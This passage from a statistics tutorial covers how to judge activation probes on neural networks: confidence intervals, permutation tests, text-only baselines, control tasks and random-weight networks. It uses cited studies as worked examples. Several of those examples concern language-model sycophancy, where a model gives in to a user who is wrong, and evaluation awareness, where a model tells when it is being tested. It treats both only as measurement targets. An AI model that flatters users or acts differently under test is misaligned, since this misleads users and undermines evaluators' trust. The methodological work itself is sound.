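These intervals don't include the variation that would come from training the probe on different texts. Nadeau and Bengio consider that variation important when the claim is about a method rather than one finished classifier.

### A perfect training score and 40 test questions

*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) reports training scores, test scores, bootstrap intervals and shuffled-label scores side by side. The probes used a model's activations just before it began to answer to predict whether its answer would be correct. Each of the 18 combinations of model, question set and prompt had 200 questions, with 120 for training, 40 for choosing the settings and 40 for testing. The table gives the ROC-AUC for five of these combinations.

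| Model and questions | Prompt | Training | Test (95% interval) | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | answer only | 1.00 | 0.57 (0.37 to 0.79) | 0.53 |
| Mistral, ARC | answer only | 1.00 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.95) | 0.53 |
| Mistral, AQUA | answer only | 1.00 | 0.74 (none) | 0.57 |
| Llama, GSM8K | answer only | 1.00 | 0.73 (0.53 to 0.91) | 0.49 |
| Llama, GSM8K | step by step | 1.00 | 0.50 (0.32 to 0.68) | 0.60 |

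All 18 training scores were at least 0.95, but this is uninformative because the probes had tens of thousands of inputs and only 120 questions to fit.

In the top row, the test score is 0.04 above the score with shuffled labels. Mistral answered 11% of these questions correctly, so 40 test questions would include only four or five correct answers. With four, an uninformative probe's ROC-AUC has a standard error of about 0.15, so it could easily score 0.57 by luck. But the interval extends to 0.79, so the test is too small to show whether the activations contain the information.

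Mistral's result on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is much more convincing. Its interval lies well above 0.5.

The AQUA row has no interval because Mistral got only 6.5% of those questions right, which leaves two or three correct answers among 40. If there are two, about 13% of bootstrap samples contain neither, so ROC-AUC is undefined for those samples. Resampling the right and wrong answers separately would keep ROC-AUC defined, but an interval based on two or three correct answers would still be unreliable.

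In the last row, shuffled labels did better than real ones. This isn't worrying with so few questions, but it shows why a single shuffled score can't replace a permutation test. A p-value requires the distribution of scores over many shuffles, while a single score can only reveal a gross fault, such as leakage that survives shuffling.

### Comparing two probes

Two probes tested on the same texts tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Comparing them text by text removes this shared variation. Suppose probe A gets 80 of 100 test texts right and probe B gets 70:

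| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 65 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 15 |

The probes are both right or both wrong on 80 of the 100 texts, and those texts don't help to choose between them. Of the other 20, probe A alone is right on 15 and probe B alone on 5. A fair coin flipped 20 times would give a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.04. If the scores came from two separate sets of 100 texts, the same ten-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.10. The coin-flip calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and like the binomial test it requires a fixed test set of independent texts.

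For the same reason, two intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. Kong and Li also trained their classifier on prompts that contained the evidence but not the claim. The interval for these prompts, 0.424 to 0.566, just overlaps the one for full prompts, which starts at 0.565. But when they computed the difference within each bootstrap sample, using the same pairs for both kinds of prompt, it was 0.161, with an interval from 0.047 to 0.275.

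With cross-validation, both probes should use the same folds, and the researcher can apply Nadeau and Bengio's correction to the differences in score. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 50 differences that average 0.025 and have a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary paired t-test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055. With the correction, t = 1.73 and p = 0.091, so the result is not significant at the 5% level.

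### Testing many targets

A researcher who trains a probe for each of 171 emotions and tests each at the 5% level should expect eight or nine false positives if the activations contain no information about emotions. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, m. Holm's method is less strict but controls the risk of even one false positive equally well. It multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. Kong and Li's main tests on three models each had p = 0.001, or 0.003 after correction.

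Correcting for multiple tests also raises the number of shuffles needed. With 200 shuffles and 171 targets, the smallest possible Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is 171/201 = 0.85, so no probe could pass, however good it was. Lowering that minimum to 0.05 takes at least 3,419 shuffles. For Zhao's ten tests, 200 shuffles are just enough, since 10/201 is 0.0498.

Using r/R doesn't avoid this limit. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles per gene. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have r = 0, so their apparent p-values will be zero and will stay zero after any correction for multiple testing.

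The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is often more practical for a first screening of many targets. It limits the expected share of false positives among the targets that pass, rather than the chance of getting any false positive. The researcher sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the k targets with the smallest p-values. If 100 of the 171 emotions had p = 1/201 (about 0.005), all 100 would pass, because the limit for k = 100 is 0.029.

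### Tiny p-values and useless probes

A p-value depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the effect. On a balanced test set of 100,000 independent texts, a probe with 50.6% accuracy has a one-sided p-value below 0.0001. The probe is almost certainly better than chance, but it is too inaccurate to be useful.

*Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López, 2017) compared permutation p-values with F-scores in 2,331 experiments, using eight kinds of classifier on 65 two-class datasets. In 182 experiments (7.8%), the p-value was at most 0.045 but the F-score was below 0.5. The classes were roughly balanced, so always predicting "positive" would have given an F-score of about 0.67. In 13 experiments, the F-score was at least 0.9 but the p-value was above 0.2.

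An interval makes the size of the effect harder to overlook. For the probe that is right 50.6% of the time, the interval runs from 50.3% to 50.9%.

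## Is the information in the model, or already in the text?

A network computes its activations from a text, and the text alone may be enough to predict the target. If most fear texts contain words like "scared" or "terrified", a program that counts words can identify those texts without any network. A probe can then beat every dummy classifier and every shuffled-label run, but this would show only that the model was given those words.

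Researchers check whether the information is already in the text by comparing the probe with text-only baselines, which are classifiers trained on the same texts and labels but without access to the activations. Interpreting the comparison takes a little information theory, because in one sense the information is always in the text.

### The data-processing inequality

The uncertainty about a target y, called its entropy, is

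H(y) = −(π₁ log₂ π₁ + … + π_K log₂ π_K)

where π_k is the base rate of class k. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the labels of the invented dataset have 1.16 bits. The mutual information between the target and a text x is the amount by which knowing the text reduces this uncertainty on average:

I(y; x) = H(y) − H(y | x)

If a careful reader could always tell the label from the text, the mutual information would be the full 1.16 bits.

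Once training is over, the weights are fixed and the activations h depend only on the text. If the text is also the only link between the target and the activations, then

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x)

The activations can't reveal anything that the text doesn't, because anyone who has the text can run the network and get the activations. This is known as the data-processing inequality. If different texts always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information as the text.

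According to *Excess Separability*, Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, and that accuracy therefore means little without a baseline. On this view, asking whether a network's activations contain a text's part-of-speech labels is close to asking whether the text contains them.

The usual reply is that nobody uses an unlimited probe, and what matters is how easily a simple one can extract the information. Suppose the texts are "I'm afraid", "I'm calm", "I'm not afraid" and "I'm not calm", in equal numbers, and the first and last count as fear. Let a be 1 if the text contains "afraid" and n be 1 if it contains "not". These are the four corners of a square, with fear on one diagonal, so no linear rule on the two word counts gets more than three of the four right. A logistic regression finds nothing to use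 and stays at chance. But if some layer also computes the product a × n, then

fear = a + n − 2(a × n)

is right every time, and it is linear in the three numbers. The layer has added no information, yet the linear probe goes from useless to perfect. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an experiment with the same arrangement, hidden in vectors of 64 numbers. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, and a probe that could also multiply its inputs together had 1.000.

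Probe scores can therefore rise from layer to layer even though the amount of information can't. They rose in Alain and Bengio's image network, although the raw image contains all the information available to the later layers.

The inequality also counts information as "in the text" when few readers could find it there. For example, Laubrock used the statement "The city of Bokaro is in India." The words determine whether the statement is true, but a reader can tell only if they know where Bokaro is. A language model's weights may encode that knowledge, while a word-count classifier has only its training examples. If a probe beats the classifier on new cities, the likely reason is that the model's weights encode some geography.

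### Targets that depend on the model

Some targets are linked to the activations by more than the text. One example is whether a text was in the model's training data. Training on a text changes the model's weights, which may change the activations that the text produces. If a coin toss decides which texts go into training, the activations may contain information about whether a text was included, even though the text itself contains none.

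Researchers often can't randomly choose which texts a model is trained on. Many test collections instead use older texts as the ones the model has seen and newer texts as the ones it hasn't, so the two groups differ in topic and vocabulary. *Excess Separability* describes a probe by Liu and colleagues that reached a ROC-AUC of 0.698 on one such collection, but a classifier that never queries the model can also score well there. The same kind of probe scored 0.540 and 0.519 on models deliberately trained on part of a dataset, where a text's date no longer revealed whether the model had seen it.

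The case is different when the classifier predicts a model's later behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse to answer. If the model always picks its most probable next word, the prompt determines the whole reply, so in principle the prompt contains all the information needed to predict a refusal. But a text classifier would have to learn from a few hundred examples how a network with billions of weights will respond, while a probe has access to the computation that is about to produce the reply.

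Kazei distinguishes whether a model will refuse from whether its answer will be correct. The activations produce the refusal, so they must encode it somewhere. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it at all.

If the probe uses activations from after the model has written its reply, the reply is part of the input. The text-only baseline's input must then include the reply too, or the comparison will unfairly favor the probe.

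### Building the baselines

The standard text-only baseline is a logistic regression on word counts with TF-IDF weighting, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, each word in a text gets the weight

count in this text × ln(N / number of training texts that contain the word)

where N is the number of training texts. Suppose that 720 of 800 training texts contain "the" and 8 contain "terrified". One "the" then has a weight of ln(800/720) = 0.11, and one "terrified" has a weight of ln(100) = 4.6. Software packages use slightly different versions of the formula. Kazei counts pairs of adjacent words as well as single words, which would solve the "not afraid" problem above, and drops those that occur in fewer than two questions or in more than 95% of them. Laubrock adds a second version that counts sequences of two to four characters, which can pick up punctuation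 and word endings.

Another baseline uses only length and format. Kazei's version includes the number of characters, words, digits, commas and capitalised words, and whether the question mentions a year. These features don't capture what the question means, so a high score suggests that the dataset's labels are correlated with superficial features of the text.

Topic labels can also serve as a baseline, with one yes-or-no input per topic. If most fear texts in the invented dataset were about illness and most anger texts about traffic, the topic alone would predict much of the emotion. But people assign these labels, so they may reflect knowledge that isn't obvious from the words. Some may even duplicate the target, in which case the researcher has to leave them out.

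The network's input embeddings provide the baseline closest to the probe itself. An embedding is the vector that the network looks up for each token before its first layer, and in most current models it is the same wherever the token appears. A linear probe on the average embedding of a text with T tokens computes

w · (e₁ + … + e_T)/T + b = Σ (share of token v in the text) × (w · e_v) + b

where the sum on the right runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The probe is therefore a word-count classifier that ignores word order. Unlike TF-IDF, it benefits from the network's training, because tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. It also has exactly as many weights as a probe on a later layer. The average matters here: the embedding of the last token alone would often be the same for every text, for instance a question mark.

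For a fair comparison, the researcher should run every baseline through the same folds and steps as the probe. The vocabulary and word weights must come from the training part of each fold, and the penalty search should try as many values as the probe's. The baseline should also receive all the text that the network processed when it computed the activations.

Comparing the best layer with the best baseline can still favour the probe, because there are usually more layers than baselines to choose from. When Kazei shuffled the labels to measure this effect, the best layer beat the word-count baseline by 0.6 percentage points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in 5% of the runs.

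### Refusals and wrong answers

Kazei's study shows how much a text-only baseline can change the interpretation of a probe. It uses 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts, 153 are about obscure ones, and 488 are about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and refused or incorrectly answered the other 549.

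The probes read the model's activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Kazei compared them with four baselines on the same folds: word counts, length and format features, those features plus the subject area, and all of these plus the question's category (well-known, obscure or recent). The category is a strong addition because it is a rough measure of how hard the question is. The table shows accuracies for Qwen in per cent, with margins in percentage points.

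| What the probe predicts | Questions | Always the larger class | Best baseline | Probe | Margin over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| The same, recent events only | 393 | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |
| Correct or not | 784 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| The same, older facts only | 296 | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| The same, obscure facts only | 153 | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |

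When predicting whether the model's answers about older facts are correct, the probe beats the dummy classifier by 32 points and the best text-only baseline by 3. A paper that reported only the 32-point margin could have presented it as strong evidence that the model has internal information about whether its answers are correct.

The refusal probe keeps much more of its advantage. Its margin is larger on questions about recent events alone, which suggests that it doesn't just detect whether a question mentions a year. That was a concern because all of Qwen's refusals came on questions about recent events, and nearly all of those mention a year. The comparison gives similar support in Gemma 2 2B, where the probe scored 83.9% and the best baseline 67.6%, a margin of 16.3 points.

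In Qwen, the probe seems to detect the word that the model is about to write. When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the model's output step, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Adding the model's own probability of starting with "As" as a further baseline could show whether the probe detects anything more.

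The correctness result is harder to interpret. Kazei notes that the 2.4-point margin is smaller than the 3.1-point standard deviation of the probe's accuracy across folds, though this is only a rough comparison because that standard deviation isn't a standard error. Kazei also repeated the comparison on 30 balanced samples of correct and incorrect answers. The margin averaged 4.3 points and ranged from 1.7 to 7.5. All 30 samples contain the same 235 correct answers, so this range understates the uncertainty, but the results suggest a small real advantage. Within older facts or obscure facts alone, the margin averaged only about 1 point and the range included zero, so the probe's advantage may come largely from recognising which kinds of question are hard.

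The contrast between refusal and correctness also depends on who graded the answers. Qwen graded its own answers, and a second grader, an AI system with web search, was stricter. Under the second set of grades, the refusal probe's margin over word counts fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points and the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8, so the correctness probe had the larger margin instead. Kazei also didn't keep questions from the same template in the same fold. This probably helps the baselines at least as much as the probe, though nobody has checked.

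### How large the margin is elsewhere

In other studies, text-only baselines account for part of a probe's score, and sometimes nearly all of it. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained probes to recognise ten emotions in short descriptions of situations, with 400 for each emotion. A classifier using only word counts scored 54.6%, and a probe on layer 11 of Llama-3.2-3B scored 63.6%, where chance is 10%.

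Word counts account for 83% of the probe's advantage over chance. The remaining 9 points are probably not luck. The test set had 800 descriptions, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.4 points if the two classifiers' errors are independent or positively correlated. The probe's accuracy rose from the input embeddings through the early layers and peaked at layer 11, so some of the gain probably comes from how the layers combine words. Many of the descriptions require combining words, such as "Passing of my mother", which is labelled "devastated", and "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", which is labelled "angry".

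The margins are much smaller in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user who is wrong or who insists on an opinion. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) had a simulated user contradict the model, then probed the activations at the end of the model's reply. The table shows ROC-AUC.

| Model | Subject of the disagreement | Word counts | Probe |
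|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Word counts do well because the replies use distinctive wording. A sycophantic reply may begin "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" Each test set had about 100 conversations, so a ROC-AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The smallest margins could easily be due to chance, even after averaging over five random splits.

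The network computed the activations from the conversation, and GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the same conversation. By the data-processing inequality, the text must therefore contain whatever information the probes used to predict the labels. This contradicts Baez and colleagues' conclusion that the probes, particularly in Llama, capture at least some structure "not recoverable from text alone". The margin of 0.08 shows only that word counts didn't recover that information.

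*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for activations. A classifier based on word counts did significantly worse than the paper's probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, even though the researchers tried several versions of the word-count classifier and kept the best. But they trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets, so the gap may be partly due to word-count classifiers working poorly when the vocabulary changes.

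The most extreme case is the test set used in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Noël trained a classifier on only the counts of 725 words, and it separated the 400 prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. With shuffled labels it scored 0.515, and prompt length alone gave 0.595. The "test" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so words like "choice" and "would" indicate a test, while "write" and "message" indicate a real request.

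Noël's finding is that any direction that responds to the format of a prompt will separate the classes in this test set, whether or not it has anything to do with being tested. Noël doesn't claim that word counts beat the published probes. That comparison would be unfair because the word classifier learned from this test set's labels, whereas the probe directions came from other prompts. Word counts also separated a second set in the same paper, of harmful and harmless instructions, with the same ROC-AUC of 0.993.

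### When the probe only matches the text

A model may represent the target even if a probe does no better than word counts. Kazei's results for Llama 3.2 3B show how this can happen. On the 784 questions, the refusal probe beat the best baseline by only 2.2 points, 95.8% against 93.6%. Llama had refused nearly every question about recent events that it couldn't answer, so refusals were easy to predict from the question and the probe had little room to beat the baseline. On balanced samples from two other question collections, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe beat the best baseline by 18.4 and 25.4 points.

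The same model also had a clear correctness signal on those collections, with margins of 24.9 and 21.3 points. Most of the signal remained when Kazei left out the refusals. Qwen's margins were only 4.4 and 9.6 points, so a study of Qwen alone would have given a misleading picture of small language models.

The result was even more lopsided in Laubrock's study, where the task was to tell German chat messages by students from AI imitations, with every message cut to 25 words. Converted from the paper's sensitivity measure, the ROC-AUC was about 0.89 for word counts, 0.85 for average input embeddings and 0.83 for the typical probe two thirds of the way through a model. The probe results show that a simple classifier can extract authorship from the activations, but they give no sign that the layers made it easier to extract. The probes might have done better at a different layer, since Laubrock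 fixed the depth in advance, or with a larger dataset, since all the messages derive from just 61 originals.

Equal scores can also hide different strengths. Suppose a text classifier and a probe each get 80 of 100 texts right, but only 65 of these are the same texts. At least one of them is then right on 95 texts, so a classifier that uses both scores may do better than either. This is often a better test than comparing the two scores directly:

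1. Within the training part, produce cross-validated scores from the text classifier and from the probe.
2. Train one small classifier on the text scores alone and another on both.
3. Compare the two on the test part.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports such gains for many combinations of its probe with language models that read the conversation. But one combination, with a small prompted model, performed much worse than the probe alone.

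### When the probe beats the text

A probe can also beat a text-only baseline because the baseline is poor. In the "not afraid" example, a classifier on single words scores 50% and a linear probe on the right layer scores 100%, but the baseline would also reach 100% if it included pairs of words. Kazei describes the study's hand-made baselines as probably a lower bound on what a text classifier could achieve, so the probes' margins over them are probably upper bounds on the probes' advantage over the best text classifier.

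A researcher can strengthen the baseline by using longer word sequences, then a small model that turns sentences into vectors, and finally a language model fine-tuned for the task. The baseline is then itself a neural network with extensive knowledge of language. If it matches the probe, the network under study may well represent the target, but so do other networks. That is a reason to compare costs when choosing a detector, but it also means that the probe hasn't identified what is special about the network under study.

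A probe can beat a strong baseline by a large margin even if training didn't produce the network's representation. Random layers also transform the text, and the probe itself can learn the task. Researchers therefore also use untrained networks and control tasks.

Removing the clues from the dataset often works better than continuing to improve the baseline. *Excess Separability* requires this for its test of whether a model has seen a benchmark. Someone who knows only an item's text should be unable to guess its group better than chance. For a fear probe, the researcher could write pairs of texts that use almost the same words, such as "the doctor said it was nothing" and "the doctor said nothing". The texts would then be much harder to tell apart by word counts.

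Matched pairs need checking too, because their wording can still reveal the label. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), word-count classifiers trained on a broad collection of risky and harmless texts scored 0.976 to 0.987 on similar material but only 0.535 to 0.567 on a set of matched pairs. Text classifiers trained on labelled matched pairs, with each pair kept in one fold, scored 0.865 to 0.955 across four such sets. On the set where the first classifiers had failed, activations added nothing measurable to the performance of the text classifiers trained on matched pairs.

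## Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can learn things that the network never computed. If the activations only identify the input, a flexible probe with enough examples may learn the rest of the task itself. Its score then reflects what the probe learned more than what the network computed.

Part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, shows how easily a probe can learn a task by itself. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave each word in a set of English news texts its most common tag in the training data, and were right 89.9% of the time. They also trained a probe on vectors of random numbers, one for each word. It scored 90.2%, because it could memorise the usual tag for each vector.

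A probe's capacity is how much it can learn in this way. A linear probe that sorts vectors of 1,024 numbers into 45 tags has about 46,000 weights. A multilayer probe first computes a layer of hidden units, then uses them to choose a tag. Each hidden unit is a weighted sum of the activations, set to zero if negative. With 1,000 hidden units, the probe has more than a million weights and can respond to combinations of activations that a linear probe can't use.

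### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They drew a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to how often the real tags occur, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. If "run" draws "adjective", every "run" in the training and test data counts as an adjective. The network can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Its score on this control task can't be much higher than the share of test words that also occur in the training data. Then

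selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang used the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

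All four probes were about equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units was nearly as good at memorising meaningless tags. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

The larger probe also made some mistakes that the linear probe mostly avoided. For example, it labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signals for proper names and plural endings into a category that the network itself may not have represented there.

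A high control score shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but it doesn't show that the probe did. Memorising one tag per word gives about 90% accuracy, and all four probes reached 97%, so they must have used some context too.

### Why the labels have to repeat

A control task measures memorisation only if the same items occur in training and testing. Words recur in both, but most whole texts appear in only one. Giving each of the 1,000 invented texts its own random label would therefore repeat the shuffled-label run from the section on luck, in which probes of every size score about chance on new texts. Such a control task can't measure a probe's capacity, and selectivity is then just accuracy on the real task minus chance.

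Many studies that cite Hewitt and Liang use this version. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes with 100 hidden units to predict whether two countries share a border. When they permuted the labels across examples as a control, accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) draws a new random label for every token and acknowledges that this guarantees chance accuracy on the control.

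The difference matters when a paper uses such a control to rule out learning by the probe. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that learns how much weight to give each token predicted a reasoning model's final multiple-choice answer with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for a linear probe. The token-weighting probe scored 28.2%, near chance, when trained on random labels. *Reasoning Theater* concludes that the probe reads out information instead of doing extra computation. But if the random labels don't carry over to new questions, even the most powerful probe would score near chance, so this control doesn't test that conclusion. The conclusion may well be right anyway, since a probe is unlikely to learn how to answer exam questions from its training examples alone.

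A real control task for the invented dataset needs something that repeats. If the texts describe 250 situations in four wordings each, the researcher can assign one random label to each situation and divide its wordings between the training and test sets. A probe that recognises situations will then do well on the control. Grouped cross-validation reduces accuracy on the control to chance because it already prevents the kind of memorisation that this control would measure. The equivalent of grouping for words is to test only on words absent from the training data.

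A control probe can also show that a measure is too lenient. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted a probe as right if the correct token was among its top ten guesses. On one task, the answer is one of about eight colours, so a probe can score well just by listing them. A multilayer probe on a Llama model scored 0.824 on this task, but the control probe scored 0.882. The control matched or beat the real probe in all six models, so the paper rejected results that would otherwise have looked like successes.

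### The control score depends on the network too

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) questioned whether control tasks measure only the probe. They repeated the tagging experiment on the trained GPT-2 and on a version with all its weights replaced by random ones. They tested two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains only a series of vectors placed before the sentence and has GPT-2 itself output the tag.

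| Network | Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Trained | Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Trained | Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Random weights | Prompting | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Random weights | Multilayer probe | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Random weights | Logistic regression | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

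The multilayer probe's control score is 69.6% on the trained network and 45.7% on the random one, so the score doesn't depend only on the probe's capacity. The probe has to recognise a word before it can apply the memorised tag, and the trained network makes words easier to recognise. On the random network, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which gives 12.6%, even though its selectivity on the trained network is the lowest, which would suggest that it learns the most by itself.

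Despite this objection, selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on the same activations. The words are equally recognisable from those activations whichever probe is used, so differences in control score come from the probes. This justifies preferring the linear probe in Hewitt and Liang's experiment.

Comparisons between layers or networks are less reliable. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy was 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so probes there rely on it less. That is plausible, but the whole gain in selectivity comes from lower accuracy on the control task. A probe could be more selective on one layer just because that layer encodes word identity less clearly, even if it represents grammar no better. Reporting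 both accuracies, rather than only the difference between them, lets readers see where a gain in selectivity comes from.

### Networks with random weights

Running the same probe on an untrained network shows more directly what the network's training contributed. The researcher builds a network with the same architecture but random weights, feeds it the same texts, and trains the same kind of probe on its activations with the same folds. This controls for the probe's capacity, the number of activations, and anything the architecture does without training, such as mixing information from neighbouring words.

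Probes often score well on random networks because random calculations can preserve the information in their input. If a layer computes as many random weighted sums as it has inputs, anyone who knows the weights can almost always recover the inputs by solving the equations. A probe isn't given the weights, but it can learn from examples which activation patterns go with which labels.

Zhang and Bowman compared an untrained LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word while updating a running state, with LSTMs trained on several tasks. Their probe, which had one layer of 1,000 hidden units, predicted ordinary tags and "supertags", 1,327 finer labels that describe a word's role in the sentence's structure. The table compares the untrained network with their bidirectional language model, which was trained on 63 million sentences. It gives the probe's accuracy on first-layer activations,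 in per cent, with all of the probe's training data and with smaller samples.

| Task | Classifier | All data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Probe on trained network | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Tags | Probe on untrained network | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Tags | Each word's most common tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | Probe on trained network | 93.0 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Supertags | Probe on untrained network | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
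| Supertags | Each word's most common tag | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

Training the network improves tagging by only 3 points when the probe is trained on all the data, but by 20 points when it is trained on 1% of it, about 400 sentences. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe on the untrained network identifies a word and its neighbours and memorises which tags go with each combination, which requires many examples. To check this, they trained probes to identify a word a few positions away, and probes on the untrained network did better than those on any trained network. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore doesn't come from preserving more information about neighbouring words.

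Changing the amount of training data for the probe can even reverse which network scores higher. With all the data, an LSTM trained to reproduce its input sentence scored 93.1% on tags, slightly below the untrained network. With 1% of the data, it scored 82.3%, well above the untrained network's 74.5%. Someone who looked only at the full-data scores would have concluded that this training taught the network nothing about grammar.

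Equal scores on the trained and untrained networks may also mean that the researcher probed for the wrong thing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules. For every property it tested, probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained network. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained version could generate good molecules, but the probes didn't measure what had changed.

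A precise baseline needs more than one random network. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests networks for brain recordings, the scores of two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. Three of the six pretrained models did no better than their random versions at classifying sleep stages, but some of those comparisons could change with another random draw.

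The researcher also has to decide whether to randomise the input embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It compared the language model Pythia-160m with 100 versions that kept its trained embeddings but had random layers above them. The random layers made the coordinates harder to decode, and by the last layer the probe accounted for only about 38% of the variation in the coordinates. Beating that score doesn't show that the trained layers improved on the embeddings, so researchers should also report the score of a probe on the embeddings themselves, which is a harder baseline.

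### Counting the bits

Zhang and Bowman's results suggest measuring how quickly a probe learns as well as how accurate it becomes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines the two into a single number, the description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels using a probe.

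A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction is cheap and a confident mistake is expensive. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe. In the version called the online code, both sides build it as they go:

1. They agree on the type of probe, its random starting point and the training procedure.
2. The sender transmits a small first block of labels, treating all K classes as equally likely, which costs log₂ K bits per label.
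3. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses that probe's probabilities to encode the next, larger block.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)

Here i runs from 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. For each i, j runs over the next block of examples, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Example j has label yⱼ and activations hⱼ.

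Here is a made-up comparison of two layers on the invented dataset, with average costs in bits per text:

| Texts | Probe trained on | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | nothing | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 126–250 | 125 texts | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 251–500 | 250 texts | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 texts | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total bits | | 661 | 861 |

With 500 training texts, probes on the two layers perform equally well. Layer B's total is 200 bits higher because its probes needed more examples to reach that performance. For comparison, encoding the labels from the base rates alone would take 1,157 bits.

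Voita and Titov applied the online code to Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, using a probe with two layers of 1,000 hidden units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

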